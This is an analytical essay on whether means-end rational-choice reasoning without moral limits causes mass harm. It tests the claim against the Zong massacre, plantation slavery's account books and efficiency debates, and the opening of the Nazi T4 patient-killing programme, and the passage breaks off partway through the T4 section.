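# Whether rational-choice reasoning without moral limits leads to mass harm: the historical cases

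## The claim, the reply and how historical cases can test them

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to a given end without judging the end itself. An engineer looking for the cheapest bridge that will carry a load reasons this way, and so does an official looking for the cheapest way to empty a district of its inhabitants. Critics of instrumental reason hold that this indifference to ends, and to the people who stand in the way, made the mass killings and famines of the modern period possible, and some hold that it was enough to cause them. Defenders reply that people used the same reasoning to end smallpox and raise incomes across most of the world, and that atrocities came from hatred, dogma and rulers whom nobody could stop.

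Both sides argue from history, but mostly from different parts of it. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman based his charge on the Holocaust, while the psychologist Steven Pinker bases his defence on the long decline of disease and poverty. Examples of harm don't refute examples of benefit, so the argument can continue indefinitely unless somebody states the charge in a form that historical cases could count against. That is hard to do because "reasoning without values" can mean several different things.

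### Means and ends in Hume and Weber

The idea that reason deals only with means is much older than the events in dispute. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but this makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such desire he would have no motive to do the arithmetic.

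A desire can then be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person picks means that won't achieve the end. Even in those cases, Hume added, the mistake is strictly in the judgement and not in the desire. If the facts are right and the means sufficient, there is nothing for reason to correct, even if the person prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

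Hume was not recommending such a preference. He thought that people have calm passions as well as violent ones, among them benevolence and kindness to children, and that they mistake the calm ones for reason because these disturb the mind so little. On his account, a decent person spares the world because he cares about it. But Hume also counted resentment among the calm passions, so an official who writes about deaths in a level tone in historical records may still have a strong and hostile aim.

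The German sociologist Max Weber (1947) turned the distinction into a classification of action in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English edition of work he wrote before his death in 1920. Two of his four types are rational, and the other two are action from habit and action from emotion. In instrumentally rational action, a person uses expectations about things and other people as means to his own ends. In value-rational action, a person acts because he believes the act is right in itself, whatever its results. Weber's examples of the latter include acting from duty, honour, a religious call or loyalty to a cause.

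Weber's value rationality does not by itself provide the safeguard that instrumental rationality lacks. His list includes devotion to a cause "no matter in what it consists", and he observed that the more absolute a value is for someone, the less the consequences of acting on it influence him. That describes a crusader as well as a conscientious objector. Talcott Parsons, who edited the translation, added in a note that the value-rational actor still considers efficiency when choosing means. Such an actor does not weigh the end against other ends or against the harm done in pursuing it. Because a fanatic can also keep careful accounts, finding a cost sheet in an archive is not enough to show that calculation drove the decisions.

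Weber's instrumental type was also wider than the one critics attack. A person reasoning this way weighs the end, the means and the side effects, and compares different ends with each other. The narrower sense comes from later writers, who mostly kept only the part about fitting means to a given end. Weber called instrumental action with no relation to fundamental values "essentially only a limiting case". Real actions mix the types, so a historian will probably not find a pure case of reasoning without values, and has to ask which element decided the matter when several were present.

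### What the formal model leaves open

Rational choice theory models people as having consistent preferences and choosing what best satisfies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two consistency conditions. Completeness means that a person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A. The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who violates it can lose money without limit. If she will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A, she ends up with A again but a dollar poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

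For choices under uncertainty the theory adds numbers. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

and the rational act is the one with the highest sum. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walk with a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same but the advice flips: 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it. The calculation needs to know how strongly the walker prefers one thing to another as well as the order. John von Neumann and Oskar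 Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet the two conditions above, and a few more about lotteries, chooses as if she were maximising a sum of this kind.

The model doesn't restrict what preferences are about. They needn't be selfish, since a person may consistently prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or her child's life over her own. A nurse and a poisoner can both satisfy every axiom. "Without values" cannot mean "without preferences", because a person with no preferences has no utilities to put into the formula, which then picks out no act. Anyone who calculates has an objective, a quantity to maximize or minimize, and somebody chose that quantity. If something is missing from the planner's reasoning, it has to be more specific than values in general.

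The political theorist S.M. Amadae (2017), in *Economics imperialism reconsidered*, argues that the rational choice theory of the 1940s replaced the older idea of rationality as the efficient use of scarce means with one based on consistently ranking all possible end states. Plantation owners and the planners of the 1930s acted before the theory's axioms were available to them, so the theory can only describe their reasoning in retrospect. Officials could have learned and applied it only from the Cold War on.

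### Three faults in one example

Critics of rational-choice reasoning tend to treat three different complaints as one: that the planners gave no weight to some people's losses, that they ruled out no act in advance, and that they had their facts wrong.

Suppose a plan gives group A a benefit of 100 and group B a loss of 150, and the planners multiply B's loss by a weight w before subtracting it. The total is 100 − 150w. With full weight (w = 1), the total is −50 and the planners should drop the plan. With no weight (w = 0), it is +100 and they should go ahead. The break-even point is w = 2/3, so the plan can pass even if the planners give B's losses some weight, as long as they discount them by more than a third.

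| Version of the plan | Effect on A | Loss to B | Weight on B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone counts | +100 | 150 | 1 | −50 |
| B doesn't count | +100 | 150 | 0 | +100 |
| Larger gain, everyone counts | +200 | 150 | 1 | +50 |
| Wrong facts, everyone counts | +100 | 60 (really 150) | 1 | +40 (really −50) |
| Plan hurts A too, B doesn't count | −20 | 150 | 0 | −20 |
| Plan hurts A too, planners hate B | −20 | 150 | −0.2 | +10 |

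A moral constraint is a rule that excludes some acts however well they serve the objective. The third row shows how this differs from giving everyone equal weight. Once the gain to A rises to 200, a planner who counts B's losses fully will still approve the plan and take 150 from B. Only a constraint, such as a rule against taking people's land or lives without their agreement, stops him.

In the fourth row the planners respect B and count its losses in full, but they wrongly believe the loss is 60. This is the only one of the three faults that Hume would have recognised as a fault of reason. More and better reasoning would correct it, which is why defenders of calculation favour cases of this type.

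The last two rows concern hatred, which the formula can represent as a negative weight, so that each unit of B's loss counts as a fifth of a unit of gain. If the plan leaves the planners' own side 20 worse off, planners who are indifferent to B abandon it, but planners who hate B carry it out anyway. When the plan benefits their own side, both groups carry it out, so their actions don't show whether they hate B or are indifferent.

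Adding A's gain to B's loss requires a way of comparing people that rational choice theory doesn't supply. A utility scale measures one person's preferences, and nothing in it makes one person's unit equal to another's. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's total gains and losses in money, counts a dollar the same for everyone. But a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, as Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738. If B is the poorer group, a sum in money will understate its loss even when the planners set w at 1.

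One way to build an absolute ban on killing innocent people into rational-choice theory is to rank any act that kills an innocent person below every act that doesn't. But almost every act has some tiny chance of killing somebody, so under uncertainty the ban may rule out building roads as well as massacres. A workable constraint has to distinguish intended deaths from risks, or set a threshold, and people who agree that there should be limits disagree about where to put them. This difficulty doesn't by itself show that constraints are confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a scholar who wants to improve his college's policy and can do so only by killing an old don who blocks every change. A natural response is that the need to kill the don is itself a strong reason to give up on the policy. People ordinarily let the means count against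 the end, and critics complain that officials stopped doing so at certain moments in history.

### Horkheimer and Adorno: reason reduced to calculation

The most influential philosophical version of the charge came from Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno, two German philosophers of the Frankfurt School, who wrote it in American exile during the Second World War. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) distinguished two ideas of reason. For Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists, reason was objective, in that the world had an order and thinking could discover which aims fitted it. Modern people use the word in a subjective sense, to mean the ability to calculate probabilities and so match means to ends. Horkheimer had already summed up the modern idea in *End of Reason*, a wartime essay, as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends", and remarked that war needed it as much as business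 did.

Horkheimer argues in *Eclipse of Reason* that if reason only matches means to ends, no aim is reasonable in itself, and two aims can be compared only as means to some third. Justice, equality and tolerance then keep some prestige as customs but have no rational backing, and calling freedom better than oppression is like calling red more beautiful than blue. If powerful economic groups find a dictatorship useful, he wrote, "no objection founded on reason can be opposed to their action". One could warn them that the scheme might endanger their own interests, but on this view they would be foolish not to try it if it had a real chance of success.

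Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) go further in their joint book, *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. They set out to explain why humanity "is sinking into a new kind of barbarism", and traced the cause to enlightenment itself, by which they meant the advance of thought in the widest sense. The opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, describes a habit of distrusting whatever fails the standard of "calculability and utility". That habit dissolved first superstition and then the Enlightenment's own idea of human rights. In the preface, they call freedom inseparable from enlightened thinking and say they aim to prepare a better concept of enlightenment, one free of blind domination, so the book isn't an attack on reason as such.

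Horkheimer's argument, if it is sound, shows that a barrier to atrocities is missing, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to commit them. His discussion of Bertrand Russell illustrates the difficulty. Russell held that ethical judgements have no truth, yet he insisted that he would go on seeing horrible things as horrible, and Horkheimer praised him for the inconsistency. On Hume's view, Russell was consistent, since he condemned cruelty because he hated it. The encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality has a harsher example, a madman who wants a nuclear war above everything else and knows which button starts it. Pressing the button fits his desires perfectly. Philosophers disagree about whether he therefore ought, in some thin sense, to press it, but other people can try to stop him without settling that question.

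Objective reason did not have a good record as a barrier to harm either. Aristotle, whom Horkheimer lists among its great exponents, argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. A convinced racist likewise believes that many of his ends are part of the order of the world.

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* is also hard to test against evidence, because its preface derives the irrationality of antisemitism from the nature of the dominant form of reason. If hatred also counts as a product of calculation, no document could ever show that hatred, and not calculation, was responsible. The thesis might still be true as a reading of a whole civilisation, but testing it against cases requires distinguishing hatred from calculation.

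### Habermas: reason as justification to others

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, thought that his teachers had mistaken one use of reason for the whole. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he distinguished instrumental action from action in which people try to reach an understanding. Someone who tells others what they must do implies that the demand is right, and they can ask why. Giving reasons and answering objections is a rational activity that can be done well or badly, and it deals with norms as well as means. Habermas's standard for a valid norm is that everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where only arguments count. He also accused his teachers of contradicting themselves, since a total critique of reason has to use reason to make its case. They had seen this difficulty themselves and accepted it as part of the project.

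By his standard, the plan in the worked example is acceptable only if B would agree to it, whatever the total. In the first version B refuses, and A cannot buy its agreement because A gains only 100 and B needs at least 150. If A gained 200, it could pay B 160 and both would be better off. The total is +50 with or without the payment, but B would agree only if it were paid. No payment can compensate the dead, so a plan that kills B's members fails this standard however much A gains.

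One objection is that the standard assumes what a persecutor denies, that B belongs among the people who must agree. Habermas would answer that a persecutor who excludes B has failed to justify the norm to everyone it affects. Whether this makes the persecutor irrational or only wicked is still contested, but the answer matters less to the historical question than one might expect. His reply directs attention to whether the victims, or anyone on their behalf, could object and be heard, and on this point he agrees with the defenders who blame unchecked power.

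Christine Korsgaard makes a different objection to the Humean picture. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she argues that the rule "take the means to your ends" cannot be the only norm, because nothing requires a person to take the means to her ends unless some norm directs her to adopt those ends. If Korsgaard is right, purely instrumental reason is incoherent as a complete account of how to act. People could still behave as if it were complete, so the historical question of whether this leads to mass harm would remain.

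### Three claims and four tests

This section distinguishes three positions. The *strong claim* is that instrumental reasoning without moral limits is enough by itself to produce mass harm. Taken literally, this is false, since companies routinely minimise their shipping costs without causing mass harm. The version worth testing is that decision-makers who reason this way will harm a group when doing so would serve their objective and they have the power to do it, even if they bear the group no ill will. The weaker *enabling claim* is that the harmful end came from elsewhere, and the reasoning made the harm possible or made it larger. The *fanaticism explanation* is that dogmatic and hateful ends drive atrocities, and that calculation had little to do with them. The enabling claim and the fanaticism explanation both hold that the end came first, but they disagree about whether fewer people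 would have died if the perpetrators had calculated less.

Four tests can help to tell these apart, and each position predicts a different pattern of results.

| Test | Strong claim | Enabling claim | Fanaticism explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order test | Calculation comes first and the decision follows from it | Decision to harm comes first, then calculation settles method and scale | Decision comes first, figures appear afterwards as justification or not at all |
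| Conflict test | Ideology gives way, and the harm stops when it stops paying | Ideology decides whether to harm, calculation decides how | Ideology wins throughout, even at great cost |
| Same-method test | The method does mass harm under ordinary objectives too, if victims stand in the way | Results follow the objective, and the method enlarges both harm and benefit | The method makes little difference to the scale of harm |
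| Omitted-costs test | A real gain for those who counted disappears once the victims count | Either result is possible | The gain was often unreal even for the perpetrators' own side |

The order test is whether the calculation came before the decision or was written afterwards to justify it. Dated documents can often show which came first, but an early date isn't conclusive, because people also draw up figures to sell a plan they have already privately chosen. Weber warned that conscious motives may conceal the real driving force even from the person who acts. It is better evidence that the calculation guided the decision if the decision changed when the figures did.

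To apply the conflict test, a historian looks for moments when calculation and ideology favoured different actions, and checks which prevailed. Weber thought that nobody can reliably estimate the strength of competing motives in advance, and that only the outcome of the conflict gives solid ground for a judgement. He suggested finding such moments by working out what a purely rational course would have been, given the participants' ends and full knowledge, and comparing it with what they did. His example was the generalship of Moltke and Benedek in the war of 1866. Any departure from the rational course needs another explanation, which may be ideology but may also be error or temper.

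This test can separate an ordinary objective, such as output, money or victory, from an ideological one, but it cannot show that the killers were irrational. If the goal is to kill a group, then killing its members even at a military loss is a rational means to that goal. Where murder was profitable, the two kinds of objective did not conflict, so the case is not evidence either way.

The same-method test compares what one method of reasoning did when it served different objectives. It follows Weber's advice to compare as many processes as possible that are otherwise similar but differ in the one factor under study. There are only a few good pairs, and they usually differ in more than the objective. For example, a wartime staff that protects its own country's ships has different superiors, information and victims from one that selects targets in enemy cities. A single pair can refute the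 idea that a method always causes harm, but it can't do much to measure how often the method causes harm.

The omitted-costs test checks whether a claimed gain remains once the victims' losses are counted, which in the worked example means setting w back to 1 and correcting the facts. It does little to separate the strong claim from the enabling claim, since planners may ignore a group's losses whether they despise the group or overlook it. But it applies to both sides of the dispute. Defenders who credit calculation with raising incomes must also count the losses of the people harmed to achieve that rise, just as a planter or a ministry should have done. If a gain remains with everyone counted, critics can still object that the plan broke a moral constraint, but not that the calculation was wrong.

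## Atlantic slavery and the plantation account books

The Atlantic slave trade is a good first test of the strong claim because slave traders earned their money by delivering people alive and had no reason to want them dead. Yet in late 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a Liverpool ship bound for Jamaica, threw about 130 captive Africans into the sea. The crew drowned 54 women and children on the first day, 42 men two days later and 36 more people soon after. Ten others jumped overboard. The owners, a syndicate that included the merchant William Gregson, then claimed £30 from their insurers for each person lost.

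The ship had left Africa with 442 captives, about four per ton of capacity, while British slave ships usually carried fewer than two. Near the end of the crossing, the officers sailed past Jamaica, mistaking it for Hispaniola. The first mate later said they had four days' water left and needed ten to thirteen days to sail back.

Under the insurance practice of the time, underwriters paid nothing for captives who died a natural death, but they did pay if the crew threw part of the cargo overboard to save the rest. For the *Zong*, the insurance payment was £30 for each captive thrown overboard, and the survivors sold in Jamaica for an average of £36. At that price, an owner who was sure of his insurance could expect £36 × p from keeping a captive whose chance of reaching the market was p, so he stood to gain by drowning anyone whose chance was below five in six. If a sick captive would sell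 for less than £30, the owner stood to gain by drowning him even if he was certain to live.

### What the court heard

A jury found for the owners, and the insurers asked the Court of King's Bench for a new trial. According to the printed law report, *Gregson v Gilbert* (1783), the insurers' barristers said that the ship still had three butts of good water and two and a half of sour when the killing began. Rain then supplied enough for eleven more days, but the crew went on drowning people. The barristers argued that the owners' side had expected "a bad market for their slaves" and was passing the loss to the insurers.

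The owners' barristers, led by the solicitor-general John Lee, denied that anyone went overboard after the rain. They added that seven of the seventeen crew had died after reaching Jamaica, so the shortage was real. They argued that the law had decided, "whether wisely or unwisely", that some human beings could be property, so this was a case of throwing out some goods to save others. The presiding judge, Lord Mansfield, said the jury in the first trial had treated the matter as if the crew had thrown horses overboard, though he admitted that it "shocks one very much".

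The three judges ordered a new trial, mostly because the evidence did not match the claim. The owners had blamed a leaky ship and contrary currents, but the delay had come from a navigation mistake. Mansfield also saw no need to kill anyone after the rain, "if the fact be so". No record of a second trial survives. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, had told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the case, and Sharp tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted for murder.

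The order test gives no firm result here. The ship's log disappeared, both men who gave evidence had been on board and had their own conduct to excuse, and the accusation of planned fraud came from lawyers for the insurers, who would otherwise have to pay. Killing after the rain would be good evidence of calculation, but the two sides disputed whether that happened. It is clearer that the law gave the captives' lives no weight beyond their price. The educational project Understanding Slavery describes the insurance claim as an extension of ordinary commercial practice, which seems right. In the early 1790s Parliament barred insurers from paying for slaves thrown overboard "on any account whatsoever", which removed the £30 insurance payout from the calculation.

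The massacre was also a small part of the harm the same business did to its captives. Ships in which Gregson had an interest carried about 58,200 Africans, and about 9,150 of them, nearly one in six, died on board. Crowding and disease killed most people who died on the crossing. These deaths could occur without a captain deciding to kill anyone, as long as owners kept finding crowded ships profitable. Most of them fall outside counts of mass killing that start in 1800.

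### The account books

Planters in the Americas left much fuller records than the captain of the *Zong*. *Accounting for Slavery*, by the historian Caitlin Rosenthal (2018), describes how planters in the West Indies and the American South used numbers to manage their plantations and ran experiments on enslaved people, moving them from crop to crop and planning their meals and lodging. Rosenthal told Marketplace (2018) that the chain of command she reconstructed for a Jamaican plantation resembled that of an American company with several divisions.

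From 1847 cotton planters could buy a printed account book by Thomas Affleck, a Scottish immigrant who had been a bank bookkeeper. It had forms for recording each enslaved person's name, age, value and daily cotton picking in pounds, as well as births and deaths, and it explained how to calculate depreciation on people. According to an account of Rosenthal's findings on the history site Bunk, the planter valued everyone he owned at current market prices, compared the total with the earlier one, and made an allowance for interest. Suppose a man was worth $800 in January and $850 in December. The planter gained $50, but $800 lent at 7% would have earned him $56, so holding the man as capital had cost him $6 that year.

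Planters measured labour in "prime field hands". A healthy adult in his best years counted as one hand, and children and old people counted as fractions. According to Harvard Magazine, Rosenthal argues that this kind of accounting flourished because of slavery, not in spite of it, since people who could not leave were easier to measure and experiment on. Some surviving books record the same picker for up to twenty years.

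The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode have collected many plantation account books. Their *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking* (2020) uses 755,005 daily records for 7,022 people on 140 plantations between 1801 and 1862. The daily weights cluster at round numbers such as 100 and 200 pounds, which could mean that overseers set targets or only that they rounded the weights. Testimony from enslaved people suggests that they set targets. Henry Bibb, who escaped and published his story in 1849, described an owner who offered prizes for picking, recorded how much each person could pick when trying hard, and later punished anyone who picked less.

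Prices changed how owners treated enslaved people. In 1849 a slaveholder wrote that a farmer could once wear out one slave and buy another, but that slaves now cost too much relative to cotton and their owners had to "make them last as long as possible". This is closer to what the strong claim predicts than anything in the *Zong* papers, because the writer expressed no hatred, recognised no limit on what he might do, and gave advice that depended on prices.

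### The claim that slavery was efficient

The defence of calculation depends on its gains. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the best-known account of the gains from plantation slavery, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman concluded that southern slave agriculture was 35% more efficient than northern family farming. Fogel later estimated that plantations using gangs, teams of workers who had to keep a common pace, were 39% more efficient than free farms. He attributed the advantage to harder work per hour, not longer hours.

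Their measure was total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of inputs:

A = Y / (Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Tᶜ)

Y is the value of output, L, K and T are labour, capital and land, and each exponent is that input's share of income, about 0.58 for labour. If two farms use the same inputs and one produces 35% more, its A is 35% higher. The figures came from a sample of more than 5,000 farms that other researchers had assembled from the 1860 census.

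This formula includes labour as a number of hands and leaves out what the work did to the people doing it. Fogel and Engerman wrote that planters used force "not cruelly, but optimally", to get the largest product at the lowest cost. They meant to correct historians who saw only sadism, but their description also fits what critics of instrumental reason object to.

Five economists and historians replied in *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976). One of them, Gavin Wright, objected to the use of 1859 as the year of comparison. As Olmstead and Rhode (2007) note in *Wait a Cotton Pickin' Minute!*, the 1859 crop was exceptional for cotton and rather poor for northern farms, and an index that values crops at market prices will record a cotton boom as efficiency. In later work Wright showed that the efficiency results depend heavily on counting each woman as a fraction of a male hand. If a plantation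 has equal numbers of men and women, and each woman counts as 0.7, measured labour falls to 0.85 per adult. With a labour exponent of 0.58, the efficiency index then rises by about 10% with no change in output. When Wright counted every adult slave as one worker, the advantage of large plantations disappeared, and only middle-sized ones in the Southwest kept any advantage. The picking records support him to some extent, since women picked only 7 to 11% less than men after 1840, though picking was one task among many.

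Historians have disputed how much planters relied on whipping to get work done. Fogel and Engerman calculated from one plantation's records that each hand received 0.7 whippings a year, and took this as a sign that rewards mattered more than fear. According to Thomas Weiss's review essay on *Time on the Cross*, the historian Herbert Gutman found mistakes in their count and calculated from the same records that somebody was whipped every 4.56 days. The two figures imply similar rates, since one whipping every 4.56 days is 80 a year, or 0.7 each for a workforce of about 114. But the other 113 people saw or heard about each whipping, so Gutman's figure is more useful for understanding how fear worked.

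Weiss reports that the efficiency estimate in *Time on the Cross* held up better than most of the book. In a 1995 survey, only 28% of economists and 35% of historians in the field rejected the proposition that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free farming. The book's mild picture of living conditions did not hold up, and Fogel himself later wrote that owners overworked pregnant women so badly that infant death rates reached extraordinary levels.

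### Violence or better seed

The amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1800 and 1860. Almost nobody disputes the increase, but historians and economists disagree sharply about its cause. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), the historian Edward Baptist called the plantation a "whipping machine". According to a summary in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, he argued that planters set each picker a quota, whipped those who missed it and then raised the quota, and that people learned to pick faster to avoid the lash. If he is right, measurement and torture together produced the gain, and this would be one of the clearest historical cases of calculation doing harm directly.

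Olmstead and Rhode credit plant breeding for the rise in picking rates. Planters introduced Mexican cotton in the early nineteenth century and kept improving it. The new varieties had larger bolls that were easier to pick. Writing in the *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015), Olmstead pointed to Sea Island cotton, a different type grown on the coast, where picking rates hardly rose over the same sixty years. Coastal planters also had whips and presumably knew what inland planters were doing. He also doubted that planters in 1800, who were already brutal, would have settled for a quarter of what their slaves could pick.

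Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, answered that seed was part of the explanation but that survivors of slavery had described torture as "the ultimate cause". He said the Sea Island comparison failed because coastal planters used the task system, under which people could stop for the day once they finished a fixed amount of work. Inland, people picked until dark while an overseer watched. The two regions therefore differed in management as well as in seed, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

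The objection is fair, and one popular answer to it does not work. A commenter on Baptist's article pointed out that picking rates for inland-type cotton rose by 1.52% a year even in the older eastern states, compared with 2.13% in the newer states to the west. Over sixty years, rates would grow to about 2.5 times their starting level in the east and 3.5 times in the west. But most eastern planters who grew this cotton were also inland, and on Baptist's account they too worked people until dark.

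The daily records are harder to reconcile with Baptist's account. One person's picking could vary by 30% or more from day to day with the weather and the state of the crop, so a quota that only went up would have been unworkable. Between 1840 and 1862, the highest picking rates also grew faster than the lowest. That would be unexpected if planters were mainly forcing slow pickers to meet a rising minimum, although individual quotas could produce the same pattern. Baptist also has no direct record of new methods of torture spreading from one plantation to another. Better seed probably explains most of the increase in picking, while violence probably kept people working near their limit both before and after it.

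Even if better seed explains the rise in picking rates, the planters' calculations still did harm. Olmstead himself says that the rise helped to increase the price of slaves and to drive the westward migration that "created so much misery". Better seed would have been a plain gain on a farm worked by free people, but on a plantation it made every captive more valuable to own and gave owners more reason to move captives away from their families, as the enabling claim predicts.

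### Counting the losses of the enslaved

The efficiency dispute was about output and the inputs that owners paid for. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, also count the losses of the enslaved. An owner kept adding enslaved people as long as the extra output covered his own cost, r. The cost to the enslaved person, c, was larger, and the owner ignored the difference. At that margin, freeing one person reduced output by r but removed a cost of c, for a net economic gain of c − r.

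An enslaved person's output in 1860 is estimated at $60 a year. About $30 of that went on the person's food, clothing and housing, and the owner kept the rest. Workers on free southern farms earned about $40, so defenders of slavery's efficiency are right that emancipation lowered output, by $20 a person. But emancipation also replaced the cost that slavery imposed on each enslaved person with a cost of $40. If the cost under slavery was $100, output fell by $20 and costs fell by $60, a net gain of $40.

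The result then depends on c, which has no market price. Hornbeck and Logan give three estimates. The first is $100 a year, about two and a half times the normal wage, because planters had to offer free workers that much for gang labour after the war, and even then few accepted. The second adds $80 for the hours outside work, which owners also controlled, for a total of $180. The third and highest uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want 150% more pay to accept a yearly risk of death one percentage point higher, the value is 150 years' income. For someone earning $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest.

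| How the cost to the enslaved is measured | c per year | c − r | Total for 4 million people | Share of US GDP in 1860 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay needed for gang labour | $100 | $40 | $160 million | 4% |
| The same, plus hours outside work | $180 | $120 | $480 million | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | $1.44 billion | 35% |

A draft of the paper, Hornbeck and Logan (2023), gave only the 35% figure, and the later range better reflects how little anyone knows. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. For slavery to break even, c would have to be $60 or less, only one and a half times what a free farm worker earned. Freed people mostly refused gang work at two and a half times that amount. The statistical-life figure is less certain, because it relies on treating enslavement as comparable to death and depends on whose income is used. Using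 the national average of $130 instead of $40 would make the gain larger than GDP. Bernoulli pointed out this difficulty with sums in money.

Paul David and Peter Temin objected in 1974 that *Time on the Cross* ignored the essence of slavery, the loss of the freedom to choose. They doubted that anyone could settle such a question without first deciding how much each person's welfare should count. Hornbeck and Logan reply that they add up dollars and don't use welfare weights, but counting every dollar equally is itself a choice of weights.

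Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which emancipation raises the welfare of the enslaved by roughly 1,200%, lowers that of free workers by 0.7% and eliminates slaveholders' profit. GDP rises by 9.1% in the model because freed people leave the fields for the North. In fact, large numbers moved north only in the twentieth century, and southern farm output was about a third lower in 1880 than in 1860. The two papers differ on output, but both find that slavery caused a net loss once the welfare of the enslaved is counted.

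Slave owners profited, but on the $420 estimate their gains equaled only about 7% of the costs they imposed on other people. Hornbeck and Logan also calculate that if the average slave had sold for $5,600, about thirteen times the price their figures imply, the owners' gains would have matched the losses of the enslaved and slavery would have been efficient. They add that it would still have been wrong. In that case, only a moral constraint would have ruled it out.

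### Which came first, racial doctrine or profit

The question for the last decades before the Civil War is whether owners would have kept slavery at a loss. The historian Ulrich Phillips, a defender of the Old South, argued in 1905 that slavery was already losing money and that white southerners kept it to preserve racial order. *The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch, 2018) describes how, in 1958, Alfred Conrad and John Meyer overturned the claim that it was losing money. They estimated returns of 4.5 to 8% on most land and over 10% on the best, when other investments paid around 6 to 8%.

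This refutes Phillips on the facts, but it does not prove that profit was the motive. Sutch points out that if cotton had become less profitable, the price of slaves would have fallen until owning them earned a normal return again. Doctrine and profit favored the same course, so the conflict test cannot be applied.

Doctrine and profit conflicted over manumission, the freeing of individual slaves. Some enslaved people were willing to pay more than their market price for their freedom, and an owner interested only in money would have accepted. Yet several southern states banned manumission in the years before the Civil War. The bans seem to have put doctrine ahead of profit, although slaveholders as a group also had a financial reason to want few free Black neighbours, who made escape easier.

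In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams made the classic argument that Atlantic slavery arose from the pursuit of profit. Planters first used white servants bound for a term of years, then turned to Africans because for about the same money they could own a person for life. He thought racism came afterwards as a justification. In response, Winthrop Jordan argued in *White over Black* (1968) that the English already thought of Africans as heathen and inferior when they began to enslave them, and that prejudice and slavery then strengthened each other.

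David Eltis argued that enslaving Europeans would have been cheaper, since every country had convicts and vagrants and the voyage from Europe was shorter. European governments did transport convicts and force them to work, but they did not make them and their children permanent property. Europeans passed up the cheaper option, which means that they did have a moral constraint but applied it only to people they regarded as their own. Profit can still explain why they wanted so many labourers, where they sent them and how hard they worked them, but not why all of them were African, unless Europeans were spared because enslaving them would have met with resistance at home from families and parishes with some power to object.

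## The Nazi killing of patients and the money said to be saved

Most victims of the Nazi programme for killing patients were German, whereas European slave traders did not enslave people they regarded as their own. Between January 1940 and August 1941, doctors and officials gassed 70,273 people from psychiatric hospitals and homes for the disabled. A member of the programme's staff later calculated how much money this had saved. This looks like mass murder by cost-benefit analysis, as the strong claim predicts. Enough patient files survive to check whether cost decided who died.

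Historians call the programme T4, after the address of its Berlin office, Tiergartenstrasse 4. In October 1939 Hitler signed a one-sentence authorisation on private notepaper. It allowed selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The medical historian Gerrit Hohendorf (2015) argues that Hitler chose this date so that a war against supposedly inferior people at home would begin together with the war abroad. The authorisation never became law, and the staff kept it secret.

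Institutions filled in a one-page form for each patient they had to report. *The registration form procedure*, published by T4-Denkmal, the Berlin memorial to the victims, explains that three doctors from a group of about forty received copies of each form and marked them with a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival. If they disagreed, the programme's medical head decided. Institutions reported more than 200,000 people, and the assessors condemned about one in three, usually without seeing them. Buses took the patients to one of six killing centres, where doctors gassed them with carbon monoxide. The families then received a letter with a false cause and date of death.

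### The argument from cost before 1939

The economic case for killing patients was nearly twenty years old by then. In 1920 the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued in a short book that the state should permit the destruction of "life unworthy of life". *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule* (Hohendorf, 2016) describes how Hoche added up the national wealth spent on about 30,000 institutional patients. Hoche classed 3,000 to 4,000 of them as mentally dead and hoped people would one day regard killing this group as permissible and useful.

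Hoche's argument relied on his sum and on a prior claim that these patients had no will to live and that their lives had lost all value, both to themselves and to society. In the earlier worked example, this claim sets w, the weight on the victims' losses, at zero. On that assumption, any cost of care would justify killing them. If he had given their lives any weight, he would have had to show that the cost exceeded it, and he did not try.

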